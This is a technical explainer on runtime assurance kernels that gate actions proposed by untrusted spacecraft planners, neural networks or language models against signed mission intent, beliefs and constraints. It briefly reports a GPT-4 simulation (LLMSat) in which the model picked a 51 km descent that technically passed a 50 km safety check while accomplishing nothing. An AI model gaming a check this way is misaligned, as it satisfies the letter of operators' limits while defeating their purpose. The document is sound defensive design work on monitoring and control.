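# Runtime assurance kernels for autonomous spacecraft: checking proposed actions against mission intent before execution

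## What an onboard permit gate is and why spacecraft might need one

A runtime assurance kernel is a small, trusted mechanism on board a spacecraft that permits or refuses each action proposed by less trusted software. This software, called the proposer, may be an automated planner, a neural network or a language model. The kernel compares every proposal with the mission intent, a machine-checkable statement of the operators' goals, delegated authority, prohibitions and budgets, and of the period for which these are valid. It relies on beliefs, which are statements about the spacecraft or its surroundings, each with a source, an age and an uncertainty. It also applies constraints, which are limits such as a minimum battery charge or a minimum distance from another object. A proposal that passes receives a permit, which authorises that exact action under stated conditions and for a limited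 time. If the kernel refuses a proposal, a fallback takes over, which is a simpler behaviour that engineers already trust.

"Kernel" here means the component that checks proposed actions and issues permits, not the core of an operating system, though it may well depend on one. Engineers have tried most of its parts separately, but no published flight appears to have combined signed intent, beliefs and constraints in a single kernel that issues permits. Evidence for the whole design therefore has to come from systems that have only some of the parts.

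### Ordinary commanding and fault protection

Most spacecraft carry out decisions that people made on the ground. Operators plan the spacecraft's next few hours or days as a sequence of time-tagged commands, run the sequence through simulators and rule checks, and send it up during a radio contact. The onboard computer stores the commands and executes each one at its scheduled time. Mistakes in the plan are best caught on the ground, where people have time to look for them and computers are much larger.

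Fault protection handles events that the plan does not cover. Onboard monitors compare measurements such as battery voltage, temperature or rotation rate with thresholds, and start a stored response when a reading stays out of range. *Glass Box at Orbit* (Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav, 2026) describes the usual form as a pre-programmed table that pairs events with actions. The response may swap a failed unit for its spare or switch off a heavy load. For more serious faults, the spacecraft enters safe mode, a minimal state that keeps power, temperature and communication secure while it waits for instructions from the ground. It typically turns its solar panels toward the Sun, radios Earth and stops science operations.

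An onboard proposer chooses actions between ground contacts, when people on the ground can't review them. Barma and colleagues describe a CubeSat, a small satellite of standard size, at an altitude of 550 km. Each orbit takes 96 minutes and a ground contact lasts about 10, so the satellite is out of touch for about 86 minutes per orbit. This assumes a contact on every orbit, which a mission with a single ground station often won't get. Waiting for approval would remove most of the proposer's usefulness, but acting without it skips the review in which people used to catch errors. A permit gate is meant to do some of that review on board. It can't do all of it, because a kernel tests only what someone has written down and can't notice that a plan looks odd, as a colleague might.

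### One action on its way to the actuators

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes the layers that turn what an operator wants into spacecraft movement. In its test case, a CubeSat had to point a fixed sensor in a direction the mission required while keeping the sensor at least 45 degrees from the Sun.

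The operators state that requirement at the top of the stack. A mission planner, traditionally a human, turns it into tasks. The task execution layer, or executive, starts the observation at the right moment and requests a route from the guidance layer, which returns waypoints, in this case attitudes for the spacecraft to turn through. A trajectory layer converts the waypoints into attitude commands, and a low-level controller converts those into speeds for the actuators. These are reaction wheels, spinning masses that turn the spacecraft when they speed up or slow down. Measurements travel back up so that each layer can correct itself and the planner can report whether the task is still feasible. The untrusted part in this test was the neural network that generated the waypoints, in the middle of the stack with conventional software below it.

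Checks at different levels of command can assess different things. A high-level command such as "Observe this target at 10:32" can be compared with the operators' intent, the authority they delegated and the day's energy budget. A wheel-speed command doesn't show its purpose, but it does reveal the torque. Hobbs and colleagues report that guardrails at waypoint level tend to intervene unnecessarily and cannot directly enforce limits on torque or velocity, whereas access to the lower layers allows a guardrail to correct a command slightly instead of vetoing it. An earlier tutorial, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), shows a nested design for an unmanned aircraft with a separate check at each level, from the stability of the inner control loop up to the allocation of tasks.

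A kernel that compares actions with mission intent therefore belongs near the top, between the planner and the executive. It cannot work alone there, because a legitimate observation may involve a turn that sweeps the sensor across the Sun. If the kernel doesn't check the path of the turn, a lower layer must check it.

### Testing, gating and fault response

Testing before flight is the cheapest protection, because an error found on the ground wastes only time. In the CubeSat project, Hobbs and colleagues ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests on the flight processor and eight with flight-type hardware in the loop. The processor tests revealed an error in the calculation of the attitude waypoints and showed that the network was issuing commands too often for the spacecraft to settle between them. Testing cannot cover states that nobody tried, and mathematical proof cannot yet fill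 that gap, because for neural networks it still works only for small state spaces and short time horizons. Radiation can also corrupt a network's stored weights in orbit, so the network on board may differ slightly from the one that passed the tests.

Runtime assurance means monitoring an untrusted function in operation and intervening before it breaks a limit. A permit gate does this by checking each proposed action before execution. It can stop a bad action whether the cause is a poor training set, a flipped bit or an attacker, as long as the action violates the mission's stated intent or a constraint. It cannot detect harms that no one specified, and it will misjudge actions if it relies on false information. It also cannot stop a fault such as a leaking valve, because the leak is not a proposed action.

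Fault response catches physical problems from any source, including a permitted action that went wrong, but only after a measurement has changed. Barma and colleagues emphasize that by the time a monitor detects a battery below its limit, the action that drained it has already happened. This is a little unfair to fault protection, because engineers set thresholds with a margin that gives the response time to work, which is good enough for a slowly draining battery. But no margin helps once a thruster has pushed the spacecraft onto a collision course at close range, or after a one-shot release device has fired. The case for a gate is therefore strongest for actions that are quick or irreversible, and fairly weak for the rest.

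Glass Box, a system proposed by Barma and colleagues, exists only in simulation. It sits between a neural network and the spacecraft and either approves a candidate action, flags it and substitutes a safe default, or blocks it. Its constraints include a battery charge above 20 percent and a collision probability below one in 10,000. Glass Box has constraints and a modelled spacecraft state, but its five stated contributions do not include signed mission intent. On its own, the battery rule checks only the present charge, so it would pass an action that begins at 21 percent just before the satellite enters the Earth's shadow, even though the charge could then fall below the limit. Barma and colleagues therefore add rules that cover the whole orbit, and any serious gate needs similar rules.

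### The reference monitor

The kernel takes its idea of a gate from computer security. The usual source is Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, which describes a reference monitor that checks programs' access to files and is tamperproof, always invoked and small enough to analyse completely. The same three properties suit a gate between a proposer and a thruster, because the gate gives no protection if the proposer can alter or bypass it, and nobody can confirm that it works if it is too big to understand.

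The Aerospace Corporation's security guidance recommends reference monitors for spacecraft, for example to control attempts to change flight software parameters. It says the biggest obstacle is hardware, because older satellites may be unable to isolate the monitor from the rest of the system. Where a full monitor isn't feasible, it suggests a partial one that verifies the digital signatures on command sequences. Signature checks establish who sent a command, but not whether the command is wise given the battery's current charge.

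The obstacle is not confined to old hardware. *Trust Without Boundaries* (2026) finds that in the core Flight Executive, NASA's reusable runtime environment for flight software, all applications run in one shared address space and the startup process assigns no privileges. A kernel installed there as another application would share its memory with the proposer. The trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold, would then include the proposer. This would defeat the kernel's purpose of checking the proposer, so isolation has to come from elsewhere in the design.

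Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, concluded that a kernel, a structure invented for secrecy, can also guarantee the absence of certain faults of commission. On a spacecraft, a kernel can ensure that no unpermitted thruster firing takes place, but it cannot ensure that the thrusters fire when debris is approaching just by refusing actions. Refusing access is enough to keep a file secure, but refusing actions may not keep a spacecraft safe, because it continues to move and use power while it does nothing.

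### Simplex

Control engineering adds something the security idea lacks, which is a way to respond after refusing an action. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wrote about factories in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. In one anecdote, a research department had found a way to raise a plant's yield, but the line manager would not have it installed because the last change to the control program had brought the process down, and the technician who wrote the program had since left. They designed the Simplex architecture to make such upgrades safe. A new and possibly faulty controller runs the plant, and all its communication with the outside passes through a trusted safety unit that can lock it into a safe state.

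Sha and colleagues divide a plant's conditions into operational states, mishap states in which damage occurs, and hazardous states in between. The safety unit has to act in the hazardous states, before damage occurs. They demonstrated the idea on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless the controller keeps correcting it, and invited audience members to put arbitrary bugs into the control software while it ran. They reported that performance could improve but never degrade.

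Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation under Sha, describes the pattern as a general technique for combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, traces its spread into aircraft flight control and spacecraft autonomy. The paper also explains that a learned component's own confidence can't replace an outside check, because uncertainty estimates get worse on unfamiliar data, where the check matters most.

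### The bet, and what it depends on

This approach assumes that engineers can verify a small checker more fully than the proposer it checks. Wika and Knight's *A Safety Kernel Architecture* argues that, for safety-critical software in general, engineers should prove properties of a small kernel and leave the large applications unproved. Hobbs and colleagues point out in their tutorial that the safety proof does not get harder as the proposer grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it each time they change the proposer.

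The clearest illustration is a sorting example from Sha (2008), *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. It pairs a fast sorting program that nobody can verify with a slow one that has been verified. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange a list but not add, delete or alter any item. The component then goes through the output once to check that the items are in order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program does the sorting. The final output is therefore always correct, however the fast program works, and Sha notes that this holds even if a human does the sorting. Without the ban on deletion, an empty list would pass as sorted, because a checker can reject only what its definition of acceptable output rules out.

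The example works because checking is easier than proposing and because a safe alternative exists. Neither condition comes free on a spacecraft.

Checking whether a turn would point the sensor too near the Sun takes only some geometry. But to confirm that a neural network has correctly found a docking port in a camera image, a checker would need to be about as capable as the network. A simple kernel can't check that part of the decision, though it could still cap the approach speed. Sha accepts that one often cannot tell whether a controller's command is correct. Simplex instead checks whether the simple controller could recover from the resulting state, and if so, allows the command. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller, based on the older 747's control laws, can handle. Many mediocre actions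 will still pass Simplex's weaker test.

Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, complained that security kernels tend to become large, complex and unstructured. A kernel that has to read signed intent, evaluate beliefs and predict orbits will be under the same pressure, and each new rule makes it a little harder to verify.

A safe alternative must be available when the gate refuses an action. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer avoid the crash. A gate must therefore refuse an earlier action, while braking would still work. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) applies the same principle to capturing a satellite, where a hold or retreat must remain feasible under the current motion and contact forces. Safe mode is a fine alternative when the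 gate refuses a photograph, but it may be a poor one ten metres from another satellite, because a spacecraft that stops manoeuvring keeps drifting.

### When a gate is not worth having

A gate can err by permitting an action it should have stopped (a false permit) or by stopping one it should have allowed (a false refusal). If the kernel keeps refusing good observations, spacecraft operators will be tempted to switch it off. Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar concern in their tutorial, from the development of an automatic system that pulls fighter aircraft out of dives. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

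According to the tutorial, runtime assurance also adds expense, complexity, certification work, components that can fail and openings for an attacker. The tutorial advises against it where a simple controller would meet the requirements, or where ordinary testing or exhaustive analysis can give enough confidence in the main controller. If the function is critical to neither safety nor the mission, a gate may be a needless complication. We can add to these cases any action that can wait for the next contact, since the proposer can then send its suggestion to the ground for people to decide.

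Operators who only want to evaluate a proposer can use shadow mode, which is simpler than a permit gate because it needs no permits or fallback. In shadow mode, a function runs on real flight data, but its output does not affect the spacecraft. Simplex included a version of this in 1995. During an upgrade, the new unit received live inputs, and the system monitored its output but did not use it until the output had settled. Shadow mode does not test how the spacecraft would respond if the proposer were in control.

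## Writing and signing the mission intent

The first step in building a permit gate is to record the mission intent on the ground. Operations teams seldom do this today, and they discuss much of the reasoning behind their command sequences in meetings without writing it down. In *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), Castano, Vaquero and colleagues point out that missions do not explicitly record how their goals relate to each other, such as which goal should give way. Teams settle this by talking, so it has to be written down before onboard software can use it.

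### From wishes to fields

The operators start with goals. Each goal needs a measure of completion, and a rank because the spacecraft can't always do everything. JPL's proposed format groups goals into campaigns, which also include metrics for progress, priorities among the goals, and the expected variability, such as how long an activity may take or how likely a camera is to reset. In one example, a tour of Neptune and its moon Triton, a campaign is complete when the spacecraft has observed ten plumes erupting from Triton's surface, with each plume counting for 10 percent.

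The operators next translate the limits from ordinary language into numbers with units. "Don't run the battery down" becomes a prohibited state, such as a charge below 40 percent. The operators also list the action types they permit, with a range for each parameter, and set budgets for energy, data or fuel so that a long series of acceptable actions can't add up to an unacceptable total. The record names the actions that only ground control may order. It also includes a start time, an expiry time and a version number, which the kernel uses to check whether the record applies now and whether a newer one has replaced it.

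Before sending anything to the spacecraft, the team should check what the planner would do with the record. In JPL's workflow, a copy of the onboard planner first runs the goals under the most likely conditions. The team then runs thousands of simulations with varied conditions, looks at groups of similar outcomes, adjusts the goals and repeats. Scientists can include more goals than the available resources allow and rank them, on the understanding that the lowest-ranked ones probably won't happen.

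Castano and colleagues tried this over three days with six participants, two of them from the project's own team. A facilitator operated click-through prototypes at the participants' request. After a colleague added a new observation, one scientist saw the likelihood of an existing one fall from almost 100 percent to 70 percent and felt it had been compromised. The scientists had also argued on the assumption that they could not get every observation they wanted, but the detailed simulations then showed a 2 percent chance of doing so. *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) describes a further multi-day exercise, again with mock-ups, in which operators managed a simulated Neptune tour across several flybys. The paper reports that the exercise largely validated the approach, and recommends a new role, the autonomy engineer, to translate between the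 planner's behaviour and the operators' expectations.

These exercises suggest that experienced staff can state intent as ranked goals. They don't show how often people would record intent incorrectly on a real mission, where there are more goals and less time. JPL's design also passes the intent to the onboard planner, with no separate kernel to check the planner against it.

### Three ways to express intent

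The simplest form of intent is a list of allowed actions. *LLMSat* (Maranto, 2024), an undergraduate thesis at the University of Toronto, used something close to this when it let the language model GPT-4 control a simulated spacecraft in the game *Kerbal Space Program*. The model could act only by calling predefined functions, and the software rejected calls with invalid arguments. A kernel with such a list checks only whether an action's type is permitted and its parameters are in range, and leaves the order, timing and reason to the proposer. This kernel is the easiest to verify, but it ignores context. If photographs are allowed, it will approve one even at the end of a long eclipse, when taking it may drain the battery too far.

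Constraints on outcomes deal with context. The usual notation writes each constraint as a function hᵢ(x) of the spacecraft's state x, which is zero or positive when the constraint holds. For a battery that must stay above 40 percent, h(x) is the charge minus 40. The safe set is every state in which all the functions are at least zero:

C = {x : hᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i}

The kernel checks whether an action would keep the spacecraft inside C, which requires an estimate of the present state and a model of the action's effects. The proposer determines everything else, including whether the spacecraft does anything useful. A satellite may therefore satisfy every constraint for years by pointing its panels at the Sun, without ever taking a photograph.

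Expanding goals into task networks preserves more of the mission's purpose. A task network breaks a goal into smaller tasks and records the conditions each task requires, its effect on the spacecraft's state, the resources it uses, and its order and priority relative to the others. JPL's tools merge all the goals into one master network, which is the main product sent to the spacecraft. The onboard planner is MEXEC, which JPL has also tried in flight. A kernel with access to the network could block a photograph that serves no authorised goal, or one that comes before the task it depends on. The proposer would still choose among the tasks that are ready and decide when to run them.

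If the untrusted planner expands the goals on board, it can attach any action to any goal, and the kernel can confirm only that the action has a label. If the goals are expanded on the ground, the kernel can compare actions with a task network that people have reviewed, but the spacecraft has less freedom to respond to surprises. A task network also needs a much larger interpreter than a list does, which adds to the code that engineers have to verify. For a small satellite, a list of actions, a few constraints and some countable goals are probably enough.

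### Delegating authority

Castano and colleagues observe that onboard autonomy in effect moves some command authority from the ground to the spacecraft. Operators use the intent record to state how much authority they are handing over. The most developed attempt to give them controls over this delegation is the Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space program (STARS), a three-year project of the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, define an autonomous system as one that achieves goals "within delegated and bounded authority" while operating independently of external control.

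In STARS, an operator supervises a satellite that inspects another one. The operator delegates by choosing among neural networks trained in advance, such as one that saves fuel or one that works more aggressively. The operator sets constraints separately, in a runtime assurance component that passes safe commands and modifies unsafe ones. In a settings window, the operator can enter a value for each constraint, switch constraints on or off, and rank them by priority. The team had also hoped to let operators reweight the mission's goals during operation, but found the method too immature to include. Constraints were easier to adjust than goals because they are outside the neural network.

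Much of the published STARS interface is a mock-up, including the settings window, the help card explaining a constraint, the diagram for setting minimum power, and the timeline of when and why the assurance component intervened. The team did connect an interface to its laboratory, where drones in a cage imitate satellites, and changes made in the interface altered the controller or its constraints in real time. Hobbs and colleagues leave a study with experienced spacecraft operators to future work, so there is no evidence yet that operators set the constraints well. The paper doesn't describe a signed record of the settings.

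Ranking constraints makes sense when they can conflict. The STARS list requires the satellite to hold suitable attitudes for communication and for charging, and at times no single attitude suits both. But a constraint that can be overridden by another is a preference, so the intent record should keep it separate from limits that must never be overridden. Different people might also have authority to change different fields. A science planner could change the goals and the number of photographs, while only the flight director could lower the battery limit or disable a separation distance.

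*LLMSat* includes an early version of the rule that some actions require permission from the ground. One requirement prohibits the spacecraft from operating autonomously above a certain risk threshold unless mission control permits it. This was meant to prevent harm to the spacecraft, people or existing infrastructure, as well as breaches of space and planetary protection policy. Maranto neither implemented nor tested the requirement, which also doesn't specify who calculates the risk. If the proposer does, it won't ask for permission when it should if it underestimates the danger. Reserving whole types of action, such as every engine burn, is cruder, but the kernel can check it without relying on a risk estimate.

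### What a signature proves

The operators compute a digital signature over the exact bytes of the record, using a private key that they keep on the ground. The kernel checks the signature with the matching public key, which can't create signatures. A successful check means that someone with the private key signed this record and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the signer was authorized to use the key, that the record is the latest, or that its contents are sensible.

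Many missions already authenticate their commands by another method, the Space Data Link Security protocol. The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), through which space agencies agree on communication standards, publishes the protocol. *scsp URI and SCSP* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard dated September 2026, cites CCSDS 355.0-B-2 as the version that established defence and agency missions use. Anyone who orders the equivalent from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), ISO 21324, will get an edition adopted from the older CCSDS 355.0-B-1, although ISO confirmed it as current in 2023 (ISO, 2016).

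The protocol protects transfer frames, the units in which a radio link carries data, with message authentication codes. The sender computes a short code from the message and a secret key, and the receiver repeats the calculation with the same key. In a draft revision, CCSDS (2021) specifies that the protection applies only at the data link layer, which handles these frames. That is not enough to protect intent, because onboard software that managed to read the shared key could produce valid codes itself. The protection also ends once the receiver has unpacked the frame, and the record then passes through onboard memory. In a shared address space like that of the core Flight Executive, a faulty or hostile proposer could overwrite it there.

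A signature on the record itself deals with both problems, as long as the proposer can't write to the kernel's memory. CCSDS offers a choice of authentication algorithms but leaves mission planners to decide how, when and where to use them, so a team would have to design this layer itself. Link protection is still worth having, because an attacker who can send commands without authentication could bypass the signed intent and command the thrusters directly, unless ground commands also have to pass through the kernel. According to *scsp URI and SCSP*, many older, commercial and small-satellite missions send commands with no authentication.

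The private key must stay secret, so it belongs in dedicated hardware on the ground that signs records without releasing the key, preferably with two people needed to operate it. The public key can be known to everyone, but nobody should be able to replace it. A single flipped bit in the public key would make the kernel reject every genuine record, so it is worth storing several copies and comparing them. The spacecraft should also carry a second public key, whose private key stays offline, so that the team can still issue new intent if it loses the first private key.

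### Old records, long delays and expiry

An attacker who can't forge a record may still capture an old one and send it again. Sequence numbers that increase with each frame guard against this, as the European Space Agency explains, but they don't help if an operator mistakenly sends last month's record in a new frame. The kernel should therefore check the record too, and accept it only if the signature is valid, the record names this spacecraft, the expiry time is in the future, and the version number is higher than any the kernel has accepted before.

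That highest version number has to survive a reboot, or a reset would make old records acceptable again. If a power failure sets the clock back to a default date, expired intent becomes valid again, so the kernel should treat its intent as expired until it has a trustworthy time. If someone mistypes version 420 as 4,200 and signs it, the kernel will reject the next few thousand correct records. A limit on how far the version number may jump prevents this.

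To revoke a record, the operators can send a new version that permits nothing beyond basic survival. On a distant mission, the new version may arrive too late. A radio signal takes about four hours to reach Neptune, and the acknowledgement takes another four. During those eight hours the operators don't know which version is in force, so they must make sure the spacecraft would be safe under either. It helps to send complete records rather than patches, because the effect of a patch depends on the version it is applied to. Setting the new record to take effect some hours after the expected acknowledgement lets the operators confirm first that it arrived intact.

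Expiry limits the harm when a revocation never arrives. A bad record stays in force until it expires or its replacement gets through. A short validity period is therefore safer, but it makes the mission depend on regular contact. For a satellite with one good contact a day, a 48-hour validity period would allow for one missed pass.

When intent expires out of contact, a kernel that refused every action would refuse to turn on the radio, so no new intent could arrive. The operators should therefore load a baseline record that doesn't expire and permits only what the spacecraft needs to survive and stay reachable. Its contents depend on the mission. Castano and colleagues note that a lander in trouble typically stops, whereas a spacecraft on a flyby can't stop flying, and a slow response may lose the mission. The flyby spacecraft's baseline may have to include manoeuvres that a CubeSat's would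 leave out. The kernel should also refuse to start an action that can't finish before the intent expires, unless the baseline would allow the action to continue.

### An example record

The example record below is for an invented Earth-observing CubeSat whose operators want to show relief agencies how far a flood has spread. A real record would give the districts as lists of coordinates and fix the format of every field, so that the ground and the kernel interpret the bytes the same way.

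| Field | Content (illustration only) |
|---|---|
| Spacecraft and version | DEMOSAT-1, version 42, replaces version 41 |
| Validity | 3 November 2026, 00:00 UTC, to 5 November 2026, 00:00 UTC |
| Goal 1 (highest priority) | Six images inside flood district D, each with less than 20 percent cloud |
| Goal 2 | Up to ten images inside farming district F, with the same cloud limit |
| Permitted actions | Turn at up to 1 degree per second; take an image of up to 200 MB; compress an image; transmit to ground station S |
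| Prohibited states | Battery below 40 percent; camera within 45 degrees of the Sun; camera above 40 °C |
| Budgets for the whole period | 20 images; 4 GB of new data; 40 watt-hours for the camera |
| Reserved for the ground | Firing thrusters; deleting images; changing software, keys or intent |
| On expiry | Use baseline record 3: charge, control temperature, listen and transmit; no imaging |
| Signature | Mission operations key M1, over all the fields above |

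### A proposal that passes and still fails

On the first morning, cloud covers the river and most of district D, leaving only the dry, high ground in the north-eastern corner clear. The proposer suggests turning toward that corner and photographing it six times during one pass. The images lie inside the district, have 5 percent cloud and take up about 1 GB in total. The battery stays above 60 percent and the camera stays well away from the Sun. The kernel permits every action, and goal 1 is complete. The next day the sky clears over the river, but the proposer has moved on to the farmland, so the relief agencies receive six clear photographs of high ground and none of the river.

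The signature proves that the operators asked for six clear images inside the district, and they got them. The mistake was in the record before anyone signed it, so a stronger algorithm or a better-guarded key would not have prevented it. The operators could fix it by requiring the images to cover 80 percent of the district between them, but that rule would still accept images taken before the water peaked. JPL's plume metric could fail in a similar way if the software counted one plume ten times.

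Something similar happened in one of the *LLMSat* simulations, which used GPT-4 in 2024. Maranto asked the model to bring back a sample from the surface of Saturn's moon Enceladus, which the spacecraft's software had no commands to do. A safety check blocked any manoeuvre that would take the spacecraft below 50 km. In one run the model chose 51 km instead and used propellant on a descent that passed the check but achieved nothing, because it could never end in a landing. A newer model might well notice the problem sooner, but the check would still allow the same manoeuvre.

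Simulating the record before signing it is the best protection, provided that someone checks where the photographs fall as well as how many there are. JPL's method uses a copy of the onboard planner, so it reveals the loopholes that planner would find. The team would have to rerun the simulations after retraining or replacing a learned proposer, even if the intent had not changed.

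## Deciding which beliefs count as evidence

A kernel can apply a correct rule correctly and still permit a bad action, because it checks the rule against its beliefs about the spacecraft, which may be wrong. When the European lander Schiaparelli descended to Mars in October 2016, it had a sensible rule to release its parachute only below a set altitude. It released the parachute while still kilometres up because its altitude estimate was wrong.

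*EXOMARS 2016*, the report of the European Space Agency (ESA) inquiry chaired by Tolker-Nielsen (2017), traces the crash to a false belief about the lander's attitude. When the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than its motion sensor could measure. While the sensor signalled that it was at its limit, the software assumed a steady turn at the maximum measurable rate, although the lander was swinging back and forth. The estimated attitude was then wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were hanging almost upside down.

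The radar then worked properly. The software converted its slant range d into altitude as d cos θ, where θ is the estimated angle between the beam and the vertical. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a range of 4 km would become an altitude of −3.9 km, which is below the limit for releasing the parachute. The thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of the planned 30 given in ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, and the lander fell the last 3.7 km. A kernel that applied the same altitude rule to the same estimate would have permitted the release.

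### What a belief has to carry

A bare number gives the kernel no way to judge how far to rely on it. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* suggests that the software choosing actions should receive the uncertainty and the age of the observation along with the predicted state, so that missed camera updates remain visible. A kernel needs a little more. Here is one belief for DEMOSAT-1, the invented satellite whose camera must stay at least 45 degrees from the Sun:

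| Field | Content (illustration only) |
|---|---|
| Value | Camera axis 48 degrees from the Sun |
| Source | Star tracker 1, through the attitude software |
| Time of observation | 09:14:20 UTC, when the tracker photographed the stars |
| Error bound at that time | 0.5 degrees either way |
| Growth of the bound | 0.1 degrees per minute until the next star image |
| Basis | Inferred |

The last field records whether a sensor measured the belief, software inferred it using a model, or someone assumed it. An inferred belief is no more reliable than its least reliable input. Schiaparelli's software calculated altitude from a measured range and an attitude that, for a critical moment, depended on an assumed rate of turn. A kernel that carried the label "assumed" through the calculation could have blocked actions based on the result.

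### Admitting a belief

The kernel begins by authenticating the source. The safest arrangement is to connect the sensor directly to memory that the proposer can't write to. On a shared data bus, the sensor can attach a counter and a message authentication code to each reading, which stops other software from forging readings or replaying old ones. Many small sensors can't compute such a code, so the software that reads them becomes part of the trusted computing base. Authentication proves only where a reading came from, and a genuine sensor can still give misleading readings, as Schiaparelli's motion sensor did.

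Next, the kernel rejects stale data. It should calculate age from the time of observation, because a message that arrived a second ago may describe the situation ten minutes ago. A frozen sensor can also repeat its last value under fresh timestamps, so it helps to check that the sensor's own sample counter is still advancing. The age limit depends on the quantity. A temperature may be usable for minutes, but the distance to a nearby satellite only for seconds.

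The kernel then compares independent sensors, which is difficult because a correct reading can look like a fault. In April 2023, a lander built by the Japanese company ispace flew over the rim of a lunar crater, and its measured altitude jumped by about 3 km. ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) explains that the software classified this correct reading as a sensor fault and ignored the altimeter from then on. According to SpaceNews, ispace's technology chief, Ryo Ujiie, said the company had deliberately included this filter to protect against a sensor failure. The estimated altitude reached zero while the lander was still about 5 km up, and the lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel. ispace had moved the landing site after its design review, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new route.

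Schiaparelli's software did the opposite. After its radar and motion sensor had disagreed for more than 5 seconds, it used the radar reading because landing without radar was impossible, and it never checked its attitude estimate. A disagreement shows that at least one source is wrong but not which one, so a kernel should not choose between them by default. It can treat the quantity as unknown, or widen the error bound to cover both readings, until a third source resolves the disagreement. This works much better for a satellite that can postpone a photograph than for a lander that is already falling.

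Finally, the kernel widens the error bound with age and tests the constraint at the worst value inside it. Let y be the expected value during the action, e the error bound at the time of observation, r the fastest rate at which the error can grow, and a the age of the observation when the action ends. For a quantity that must stay at or above a limit L, the kernel issues a permit only if

y − (e + r·a) ≥ L

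For an upper limit, it adds the error and checks that the result stays at or below the limit.

Suppose a proposed action would hold DEMOSAT-1's camera 48 degrees from the Sun for five minutes, and the last star image is 22 minutes old. At the start of the action, the worst-case angle is 48 − 0.5 − 2.2 = 45.3 degrees, which is allowed. At the end it is 48 − 0.5 − 2.7 = 44.8 degrees, so the kernel rejects the action. If the satellite takes a new star image first, the worst-case angle at the end is 47 degrees and the same action passes.

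With several quantities, the kernel needs a set of possible states instead of a single interval. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) builds this set from every state within a known error bound of the estimate. In the notation used for the safe set, the kernel would require hᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every state x within that bound. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) notes that most work on such robust safety conditions assumes the controller has the true state. The paper's condition preserves the original limits when the uncertainty is small, but guarantees only looser limits when it is larger.

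### Why a covariance is not an error bound

The formula is only as accurate as the values of e and r, and values taken from the navigation software may be unreliable. Most spacecraft estimate their state with a Kalman filter, which predicts the next state from a model of the motion and corrects the prediction with each measurement. The filter also outputs a covariance, a matrix that describes the estimated spread of its errors.

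Even a correct covariance only describes how probable errors of different sizes are. If the errors follow a bell curve, about one in 370 is larger than three standard deviations, and there is no maximum error. The covariance is also correct only if the filter's models are correct. A filter usually treats disturbances as random pushes that average out, but a leaking thruster pushes constantly in the same direction. The estimate can then drift far from the truth while the covariance stays small. A guaranteed disturbance bound would have to limit the largest push, whatever its pattern.

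Filters are often overconfident. *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (2026) tested four filters that use laser scans to track the position of a moving sensor. On 12 tracks, the position errors looked unremarkable, but the region that was supposed to contain the true position 90 percent of the time almost never did. All four filters assumed that their map was exact. In simulations of deep-space navigation, *Fully Multiplicative Attitude and Orbit Determination for Deep space Navigation* (2026) found that a standard filter's errors spread well beyond its reported covariance, including in position, velocity and attitude. A newer filter did much better.

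A more precise sensor can make a nonlinear Kalman filter more overconfident. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Nonlinear Kalman Filters via Covariance Recalibration* (2024) explains that these filters approximate curved relationships, for instance with straight lines, and understate the resulting error. When sensor noise is low, the approximation accounts for more of the total error, and the actual error can rise as the noise falls. Engineers can inflate the covariance, which represents the filter's uncertainty, but finding the right factor usually takes extensive tuning.

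A large covariance is therefore a good reason to refuse an action, but a small one is not enough to permit it. The bound on estimation error has to come from other sources, such as sensor calibration, comparison with an independent reference, and the largest torque or force that could act on the spacecraft. This bound is still an assumption, and engineers should record it as one.

The proposer's own account of the state is even weaker evidence. If a language model reports that a docking port is clear and then proposes advancing for that reason, a kernel that relies on the report checks only that two of the model's outputs are consistent. The report can still suggest what to measure.

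### What the robot can undo

Checking every belief to the same standard would be slow. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the standard for each belief according to whether the robot could undo the action that relies on it. They tested this method, asymmetric knowledge-level replanning (AKR), on a simulated rover that maintains an uncrewed base near the Moon's south pole and uses a language model as its planner.

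They define an action as irreversible if the rover's reversible actions can't restore the state before it. Only two actions at the base qualify: pulling a module out of a power unit that is switched on, which ruins the connector, and handing over cargo at its destination, where it locks in place.

AKR treats each fact about the base as true, false or undecided. It starts with a trusted set of facts, such as surveyed locations. After that, it updates facts only from measurements, never from the inventory record or the planner's claims. When the rover picks something up, for example, AKR checks the jaw angle, the lift height and the motion in the camera image, and ignores the arm controller's signal that it has finished. If the measurements are inconclusive, AKR marks the fact as undecided, even if it was settled before.

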